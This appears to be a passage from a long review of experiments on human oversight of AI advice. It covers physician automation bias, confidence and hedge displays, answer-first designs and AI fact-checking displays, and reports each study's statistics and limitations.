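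The first trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each case came with a ChatGPT recommendation that the physician could consult or ignore, and according to NEJM Clinician about 70% of participants consulted it. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

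According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), physicians reviewing a case listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Reviewers scored each part without knowing which advice the physician had seen.

Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Both groups had sound advice in three of the cases, so the gap in the flawed cases was probably about twice as large, or 28 points. The flawed advice lowered scores even though the answer form required physicians to write down evidence against each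 diagnosis, which should have prompted some doubt.

### Automation bias, or just bad information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial had found the ordinary effect of wrong information, not a bias specific to automation. A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter can also mislead a physician.

The design can't rule this out, because everyone's advice came from the same AI. The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, but never compared an AI with another source. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give two more groups the same recommendations, flawed and error-free, and attribute them to a human specialist. Then

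effect peculiar to automation = (points lost to flawed advice from the AI) − (points lost to the same flawed advice from the specialist)

If physicians' accuracy fell by 14 points whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a specialist, Zwaan and colleagues would be right. If it fell by 14 points with the AI label and 9 with the specialist label, five points would be due to the AI label. Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment made a similar comparison and found no significant effect of the label on accuracy, which favours Zwaan and colleagues' view. But the Greek teachers deferred more to an algorithm than to a colleague when the suggested mark was too harsh.

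A group given no advice would show how much of the 14-point difference was harm from flawed advice. If unaided physicians would have scored 79%, correct advice helped about as much as flawed advice hurt. If they would have scored 73%, flawed advice neither helped nor hurt on average.

Even equal losses under both labels would not show whether physicians had stopped looking for evidence themselves, which is what automation bias means. To find out, the researchers would have to record what the physicians looked up. The remedy depends on the cause. If physicians believe any plausible written advice, warning them about computers in particular is unlikely to help much. Some sign of which recommendations are bad would help them more.

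### A traffic light built from three other models

Qazi and colleagues tested such a sign in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). This time 72 physicians evaluated six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained serious planted errors. The entry requirement was at least ten hours of training on language models, according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw two cues:

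- ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions
- a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour

The benchmark figure was meant to set expectations about ChatGPT in general, while the rating was meant to direct attention to doubtful cases. The rating was the mean of accuracy ratings from three language models of different families. If they rated a recommendation's accuracy at 90%, 85% and 80%, the physician would see 85% and presumably a green light. With ratings of 45%, 30% and 15%, the physician would see 30% and presumably a red light.

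Averaging the models' ratings hides disagreement between them. Ratings of 95%, 95% and 20% have the same mean as three ratings of 70%, but a physician would probably want to know that one model had detected a serious problem.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), a result compatible with anything from a trivial benefit to a very large one. This gain cannot be directly compared with the 14 points lost in the first trial, because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and the second had no group with error-free advice. Some of the gain could also have come from green lights that persuaded physicians to use sound recommendations they would otherwise have ignored, rather than from physicians catching more errors.

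Because the same physicians saw both cues, the trial can't show which one worked. The benchmark figure may have produced the whole effect by making physicians warier of every recommendation, or the rating may have produced it alone. This matters in practice because a hospital can print a benchmark figure once but has to run three more models on every case to produce the rating. A trial with four groups (neither cue, the benchmark figure only, the rating only, both) would separate the two effects. With the same 72 physicians, it could estimate the effect of each cue about as precisely as this trial estimated their combined effect, provided that neither cue changes the effect of the other.

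Half of the recommendations shown to the physicians contained serious errors, so unless ChatGPT scored around 50% on the benchmark, the benchmark figure overstated how reliable those recommendations were.

#### When the rating models share an error

Averaging the ratings of three models helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model wrongly approves one in five bad recommendations. If their mistakes are independent, all three approve a bad recommendation 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If instead half of each model's mistakes fall on the same cases, perhaps because all three were trained on the same outdated guideline, they all approve about 10% of bad recommendations, more than twelve times as many. The physician sees a green light beside each of these recommendations and may reasonably take it as independent confirmation.

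The trial probably gave the rating models an easier job than a hospital would, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. A second model that can solve the case will tend to detect such an error. ChatGPT's own mistakes are more likely to occur on cases that are hard for language models generally, so the rating models may well make the same mistakes. A better test would collect the AI's natural mistakes and count how many got a green light.

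### What a confidence figure has to get right

A confidence figure should be calibrated, meaning that the AI is right in about 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. It should also be higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong, a property called discrimination. A figure can have either property without the other. The table shows three invented systems that give identical answers to 300 cases and differ only in the confidence they display.

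| | Right answers | System A displays | System B displays | System C displays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy cases | 90 | 90% | 99% | 70% |
| 100 middling cases | 70 | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| 100 hard cases | 50 | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Calibration error | – | 0 | 19.7 points | 0 |
| Discrimination | – | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The last two rows use measures that Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) define in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For calibration error, they sort answers into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

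calibration error = Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |average confidence − accuracy|

For system B this is (9 + 20 + 30) ÷ 3, or 19.7 points. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

System C is perfectly calibrated, since it always displays 70% and is right 70% of the time, but it doesn't help an overseer choose which cases to check. If she has time for 100 cases, she will find about 30 of the 90 errors by picking at random. With system A, she can check the 100 cases marked 50% and find 50 errors. A benchmark figure is like system C at best, because it is the same for every case. If she looked only at the ranking, system B would lead her to the same 100 cases as A, but she might see "80%" on them and decide that none needed checking.

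Steyvers and colleagues tested how well a language model's users can tell how confident it is. They measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. Participants read the model's answers and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Across the three models in the study, the models' confidence had a discrimination (how well it separated right answers from wrong ones) of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for participants' estimates. Participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities therefore contained usable information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

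In a second experiment, people became more confident as explanations got longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong. The explanations ranged from a bare statement, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", to around 100 words. Discrimination, the measure of how well people told right answers from wrong, was slightly lower with long explanations (0.54) than with the bare statement (0.57), a difference consistent with chance.

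The explanations' wording also varied between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure". Steyvers and colleagues simulated an accurate display of the model's confidence by keeping only the responses to explanations whose wording matched it. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. The participants were laypeople, and most of the questions were specialist ones. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Recognising a doubtful answer is useful if the overseer can find a better one or pass the case to someone who can. A physician is better placed to do that, which is one reason to expect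 a traffic light to help more in a hospital than in an online survey.

### Hedges in the AI's own words

People respond strongly to small differences in phrasing. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the order of "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. But the overall range is very large, and people will presumably accept many errors from a model that says "certain" too often.

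In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedged AI answers with 404 people, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any sources. Most had help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on four of the eight. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but...").

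| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with general hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |

Only the first-person hedges had a significant effect compared with the unhedged AI. They raised people's accuracy almost to the level of those who had no AI. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without AI were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people with the unhedged AI.

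Kim and colleagues placed hedges in the AI's answers at random, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong. The hedges helped because they made people more cautious about an AI that was wrong half the time, and people could look things up. When the AI hedged in the first person, the share of people who reported searching the internet rose from 23.0% to 34.1%.

Random hedges could do harm with a more accurate AI. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same, a hedge would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 26% of the time (3.0 ÷ (3.0 + 8.4)). The same calculation gives about 43% for general hedges. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that a good AI should hedge mainly on its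 wrong answers.

It is less clear whether the first-person wording itself matters. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. On hedged answers, the general wording reduced agreement more, from 84.7% to 70.9%, compared with 79.5% to 73.4% for the first-person wording. People in the first-person group seem to have become warier of the system as a whole, including its unhedged answers. They were also less willing to use it again, which might be a drawback if the system is usually right.

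### Highlighted words and standing disclaimers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. A display can colour the words that had a low probability. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared this design with two others in an experiment with 400 people. One group saw words in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. A second group saw a disclaimer after every piece of advice, reminding them to verify it. A third saw an argument for the AI's answer but had to work out the answer themselves. The control group saw plain advice.

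Participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice that was often wrong. Answering first may itself reduce overreliance, so the experiment is a demanding test for any further design. The results for the LSAT questions use close relatives of Schemmer and colleagues' two measures:

| | Relative AI reliance (good advice adopted) | Relative self-reliance (bad advice resisted) |
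|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Standing disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Highlighted words | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Answer left unstated | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Highlighting helped people resist bad advice (p = 0.01), but they also seemed to adopt less of the good advice, though not significantly less. Only the disclaimer significantly improved how often people adopted good advice relative to bad. People who saw it adopted good advice 1.62 times as often as bad, compared with 1.17 times for plain advice (p = 0.04).

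There are good reasons to doubt that one fixed sentence had this effect. The result rests on two questions and is one of dozens of comparisons, and no design improved the balance in the bean task. People can't use a fixed sentence to tell which advice is bad, and Bo and colleagues themselves expect that users might learn to ignore it, as doctors do with drug alerts. The word "Verify" did not help Skitka's students, and *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reports that a notice saying "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. That review found the evidence for general warnings weaker and more mixed than for any other kind of cue.

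Highlighting low-probability words can also mislead physicians. The model may give a word a low probability only because a synonym would fit as well, and it can give a very high probability to every word in a false sentence.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that highlighting can even increase agreement with an AI. The researchers gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, while the others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or words shaded by probability.

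No display improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% with a single score to 65.7% with no scores. Shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, but there was no sign that people became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The single score and the step-by-step scores lowered people's confidence in their own answers but not their agreement with the AI. People who saw step-by-step scores opened the AI's links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no scores, and they also searched the web less often.

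Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step display was clear enough for people to assess the answer without outside sources. If so, it gave them a false sense of having checked, since their accuracy did not rise. The scores may have been at fault, because a display can't direct people to errors that the scores miss. The researchers deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates, because they wanted to reflect current practice, in which models often report high confidence in wrong answers.

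### Explaining why the AI is unsure

A written account of the AI's doubts might show the overseer where to look, for example by pointing out that two sources conflict, which a percentage can't do. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested this with 208 people who checked eight factual claims with an AI's help. Everyone saw the AI's verdict (true or false), a certainty percentage, and two documents they could open. One group also read why the AI was certain or uncertain, another read an ordinary explanation of the verdict, and the rest read only a sentence restating the verdict and percentage. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

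| | Reasons for uncertainty | Ordinary explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |

Overreliance was lowest among participants who read explanations of why the AI was uncertain, but the differences between groups were not significant. These participants also followed slightly fewer of the AI's correct verdicts, so the lower overreliance more likely reflects general caution than better judgment. Some participants found the explanations contradictory and confusing.

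In the example that Warren and colleagues print, the AI rates a claim about windmills "False" with 31% certainty. Anyone who read that figure as the probability that the claim is false would have badly misjudged the AI's confidence, since with only two possible verdicts, a 31% chance of "False" would make "True" the better answer. The researchers based certainty on entropy, a measure of how evenly the model's probability is spread over the two verdicts. If they subtracted the entropy (in bits) from one, 31% certainty corresponds to a probability of about 82% that the claim is false.

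People did use the verdict more when certainty was above 50% (62.6% of the time, compared with 46.5% below it). Part of that difference may come from the claims themselves, since the high and low figures belonged to different claims. (Researchers have also tested confidence scores among the many ways of showing an AI fact-checker's work.)

The documents seem to have mattered more than any account of the AI's confidence. Participants reported using the documents in 67.8% of decisions and the certainty figure in 31.0%, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier experiments, most people never clicked on the links to outside sources. Here the evidence was one click away in the same window, which made checking easy. Written explanations of either kind reduced this checking. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55%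 to 57% of those with one.

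## Making doctors judge before they see the AI's answer

An overseer can ignore a confidence rating and accept the AI's answer without thinking about the case. Cognitive forcing designs make this harder. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists, diagnostic time-outs and instructions to rule out an alternative make doctors question their first impression. The simplest version for AI advice is to ask overseers for their own answer before showing them the AI's.

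*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) explains why making people judge first should work. People mostly think quickly and automatically, but checking every explanation takes slow, deliberate thought. So they rely on a general impression of how good the AI is to decide whether to follow its advice. Someone who has to answer first must look at the evidence before seeing any advice.

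*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) describes two possible effects of answering first. People could compare their answer with the AI's and recheck the evidence when the two differ. But they could also become committed to their answer and reluctant to abandon it even when the AI is right. On Schemmer and colleagues' measures, both effects should raise relative self-reliance, but commitment should also lower relative AI reliance.

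### Three forcing designs in a nutrition task

Buçinca and colleagues showed photographs of meals to 199 online workers. For each meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave the right advice for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

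Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the AI's suggestions and explanations immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure. The rest used one of three forcing designs:

- answering first, then seeing the advice and revising
- waiting 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the image
- clicking a button to see the advice

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
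| Found the main carbohydrate source, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance on this measure from 64% to 48%, but people without AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. The forcing designs therefore probably made people somewhat more reluctant to follow good advice too. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than a delay.

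Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. They base this on a correlation in which people who liked and trusted the system less did better when it was wrong. These people may have liked it less because they had caught its mistakes. Average ratings of how much people wanted to use the system did not differ significantly between the forcing designs and the ordinary displays (3.62 and 3.78 out of 5).

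The forcing designs may also have helped some people more than others, but the evidence is thin. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by how much they enjoy mentally demanding activities. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy such activities more, and from 3% to 6% among the others. Only the first increase was significant. But both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the main carbohydrate source (8% to 29% and 9% to 26%). Those who enjoy such activities more were also the only group that liked the forcing designs significantly less.

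Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only when it is most likely to improve the decision. A later section describes a similar approach, in which forced pauses are adapted to a person's trust.

### Testing the order by itself

Yan's experiment tested answering first without the other two designs. The participants were 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, 218 of whom were in the main analysis. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, each from four options. One group chose before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise, while another saw the recommendation first. Six of the 12 recommendations were misleading. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes, finished the work and participated in other ways. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the quiet student wasn't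 engaged.

Answering first helped people resist the misleading recommendations. The odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason were 1.91 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59), which would raise a 40% success rate to 56%. The odds of copying the misleading recommendation in full fell by 60%. When the recommendation was right, answering first had no significant effect on accuracy (odds ratio 0.82, interval 0.60 to 1.13), although the interval includes a considerable loss.

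*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found stronger signs that doctors stick to their first diagnosis. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of chest disease. Eleven saw the AI's assessment with the image, and eight recorded their own diagnoses first. Those eight changed only 5% of the diagnoses the AI disagreed with.

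On the findings with the clearest right answers, when the AI was wrong, radiologists who answered before seeing its answer were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw it immediately. When the AI was right, those who answered first were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. Both differences could be due to chance. If both were real, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time, because it would add 4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lose 2 when it was right.

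Whether radiologists answered before or after seeing the AI's advice mattered little for findings that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, 67% of radiologists' diagnoses agreed with it if they saw the flag from the start and 65% if they answered first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have looked harder for dangerous conditions whatever the AI advised. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so answering first did not noticeably lengthen the work. However, radiologists who had answered first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, so some errors that a colleague might have caught could go through.

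### Heart sounds and an AI that kept getting worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) found that answering before seeing the AI's advice did not help doctors cope with an AI that was breaking down. Their 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

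Half of the doctors saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others classified the recording first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Doctors who answered first did no better overall, and in the last block they scored 52.1%, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

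The two groups' accuracy changed differently over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but the gap in the last block alone could be due to chance (p of about 0.09, calculated from the published standard deviations). The trial is therefore better evidence that answering first didn't help than that it did harm.

In the last block, the AI always gave the wrong one of two possible answers, so every switch to its answer replaced a correct classification with an incorrect one. Doctors in the answer-first group switched often enough that their final accuracy fell below their unaided accuracy, which had not declined significantly over the four blocks.

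Afterwards, only three doctors in each group (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% reported a decline.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that doctors doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Doctors in the answer-first group became less confident in their initial classifications, even though those classifications did not become less accurate. Their confidence was significantly lower by the third block, while their trust in the AI was significantly lower only by the fourth. This difference in timing is weak evidence that self-doubt came first. Doctors rated their confidence on every recording but their trust only twice per block, and the trust ratings varied more, so a drop in trust would take longer to detect than an equal drop in confidence.

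The advertised accuracy gave doctors a good reason to defer. Let *h* be the doctor's accuracy and *a* the AI's. If their mistakes are independent and there are two possible answers, then

chance that the doctor is right when they disagree = *h*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)]

When a doctor who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96% of the time, the chance that she is right is only 14%. A doctor who believed the 96% figure should therefore have switched to the AI's answer in most disagreements. If the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, the chance that she is right rises to 73% and she should keep her answer, but she has to notice the fall to know this.

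Her best evidence of a decline is how often she disagrees with the AI. On the same assumptions, she would disagree with it on an average of 2.6 recordings in the first block, 4.4 in the second, 5 in the third and 8 in the fourth. Answering first should have made this increase easier to see, but 33.3% of the doctors who did so reported a decline when asked, compared with 41.7% of the others. The procedure did not include telling doctors the right answers, and doing so might not have been enough, since the doctors studied by Vinas and colleagues saw every patient's outcome and still misjudged the value of the AI's labels.

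### A second opinion that echoes the first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders using a more elaborate system. Seventy American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with help from a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. For each case, doctors gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

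In one group, the AI analysed the case before the doctor answered. In the other, the doctor answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical websites, and then pasted the case and the answers into the system. The AI could also produce a table of the diagnoses proposed by the doctor, by the AI and by both, with comments on the evidence for each.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
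| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors did better with the AI than with ordinary resources, whether they saw its analysis before or after making their own judgment. The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient (p = 0.026).

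These scores mostly measure whether doctors took good advice. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI was more accurate than the doctors, so following it usually helped. The nearest thing to a measure of harm is the 12 cases in the doctor-first group where scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell after the doctor consulted the AI. Those scores rose in 52 cases.

The second opinion was also less independent than the researchers intended. They had told the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it could already see them. In a sample of cases from the doctor-first group, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen the doctor's answers. An AI that repeats a doctor's mistake can't help her catch it, and its agreement may make her more certain. One way to avoid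 this is to have the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's answers, and to keep the result hidden until she has committed to them.

It is unclear how much the table of agreements and disagreements helped. Both groups could see it, and in about 10% of the doctor-first cases the AI failed to produce it. Everett and colleagues point out that in an earlier trial with the same cases, an ordinary chatbot did not significantly improve doctors' scores. But 32% of the doctors in that trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one, so greater experience might explain some of the improvement.

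### What might explain the different results

Lack of skill does not explain the heart-sound result. The doctors' unaided classifications were better than their final ones once the AI began to fail, and adjusting for experience and self-rated skill did not change the conclusions.

People's confidence in their own skill may matter more. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found that pathology experts relied less on an AI if they had more experience or had been more confident in their unaided estimates. In a puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the odds of switching to the AI's answer were 42% lower for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale. This fits Schlicker and colleagues' explanation, but average confidence in the heart-sound trial fell by only 0.35 points. At the puzzle experiment's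 rate, that would raise the odds of switching by about a fifth, which is too little to explain much of the lost accuracy.

Time pressure is not a convincing explanation either, because the heart-sound doctors could replay each recording as often as they liked. Time pressure may still worsen the problem in a hospital. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate about 7% of the time. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but it increased reliance on the AI and made the resulting errors larger. Earlier experiments have found mixed results on whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more or less.

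A more promising explanation is that the tasks differed in how much detail people could compare. Yan's trainee teachers could check two plans, and the reasons for them, against a written description of the classroom. In the nutrition task, the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so someone who had already spotted the main source of carbohydrates could see that it was missing from the list. But a doctor who heard a murmur and saw the AI's answer "normal" could only listen again and decide whether to trust her own hearing or a system advertised as 96% accurate. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by varying the amount of detail while keeping the task the same.

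It may also matter whether the system points out disagreements or leaves people to notice them. Everett and colleagues' table shows them within a single case. In the heart-sound trial, each disagreement was obvious, but doctors had to notice for themselves that disagreements were becoming more common. Software could count the disagreements and warn doctors when there are too many. If a doctor and an AI normally disagree on 26% of recordings, eight or more disagreements would occur by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 blocks of ten recordings, so a warning would be justified. Smaller increases are harder to detect, since about a quarter of normal blocks would have four or more disagreements. A hospital could detect them sooner by pooling many doctors' cases, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers monitor for malfunctions instead of leaving this to individual doctors.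 The count is only informative if doctors record their answers before they see the AI's, which is a reason to ask for a first judgment even where it doesn't improve the decision at hand.

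## Ten ways of showing an AI fact-checker's work

A display can withhold the AI's verdict and show the overseer only the evidence the AI found. This is more drastic than asking the overseer for a first answer, which only delays the verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested withholding the verdict in a comparison of ten displays at Google DeepMind.

The overseers had to judge whether a sentence written by a chatbot was accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical example is the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the right answer. The overseers were online workers without special training in fact-checking. They could search the web whether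 or not they had the AI's help.

### How the AI reaches a verdict and a confidence figure

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks written by people. It worked through five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotations, copied word for word.
4. Explain whether the quotations support each claim.
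5. Give a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

The AI did this 50 times for each sentence. Software discarded the runs that broke the formatting rules, which left about 33 on average. The AI's overall verdict was the one that most of these runs reached, and

confidence = runs that reached the majority verdict ÷ runs that passed the format check

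With two possible verdicts, confidence lies between 0.5 and 1. If the AI judges a sentence accurate in 20 of 33 runs, the verdict is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. If it does so in 31 runs, the confidence is 0.94. The figures were fairly well calibrated, but they only measure how consistently the AI reaches the same verdict. If it makes the same mistake in every run, the wrong verdict gets a confidence of 1.

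### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while individual workers without help were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, and a majority vote of the workers was right on 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore accepted the AI's verdict on the other 1,638 sentences and the workers' vote on these 280. Combined accuracy was 89.3%, and the gain over the AI alone was

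(280 ÷ 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The researchers chose 0.62 because it was among the best thresholds for these same sentences, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new sentences. However, a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

The figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and that about 111 of these were among the 280 that went to people. The 15% of sentences routed to people therefore contained almost half of the errors, which saves overseers a lot of work. But the AI was more confident about the other 125 or so errors, and no person reviewed them, so a better display couldn't have helped overseers catch them.

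### What the ten groups saw

In the next round, ten separate groups of workers rated the doubtful sentences. One group saw no AI output, and the others each saw different parts of it. Every display included a warning that the information might be misleading. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences, which is lower than the accuracy of a majority vote.

| Display | Accuracy | Effect when the AI was wrong |
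|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | – |
| Search results | 68.7% | Not significant |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | Not significant |
| Quotations and reasoning | Not significantly above no help | Not significant |
| Quotations, reasoning and confidence | Not significantly above no help | Not significant |
| Overall verdict | Not significantly above no help | Not significant |
| Overall verdict and confidence | Not significantly above no help | Worse (odds ratio 0.70) |
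| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | Worse (odds ratio 0.46) |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Not significantly above no help | Worse (odds ratio 0.53) |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | Not significant |

(One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for the group without help, but only 67.3% fits the other published figures.)

Search results with quotations were the only display that significantly improved accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, workers who saw this display were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. When the verdict was wrong, the display did no detectable harm, and workers who saw it were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.4% for workers without help.

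Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts had a much larger effect, making workers more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The published estimates imply that workers who saw them were right about 88% of the time when the AI was right, but only about 43% of the time when it was wrong. On a set of sentences where the AI is right only 60% of the time, the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

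By these estimates, showing reasoning and verdicts would lead to higher accuracy than showing quotations alone if the AI were right more than about 72% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some other displays outperformed quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident, but on those sentences the AI alone did better than workers with any display.

### How firm the result is

The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts together is statistically significant (p < 0.001). It also appeared in a separate test in which workers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. In that test, when the AI was wrong, the odds of a correct rating were about a third as high for workers shown both reasoning and verdicts as for unassisted workers offered the same bonus.

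In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, higher pay reduced overreliance. In this study, the bonus raised the accuracy of workers without AI help from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI got wrong, but it did not make workers who saw the AI's verdicts less likely to follow its mistakes. This may be partly because the maze bonus rewarded every correct answer, while this one paid nothing to a worker who improved from 60% to 75%.

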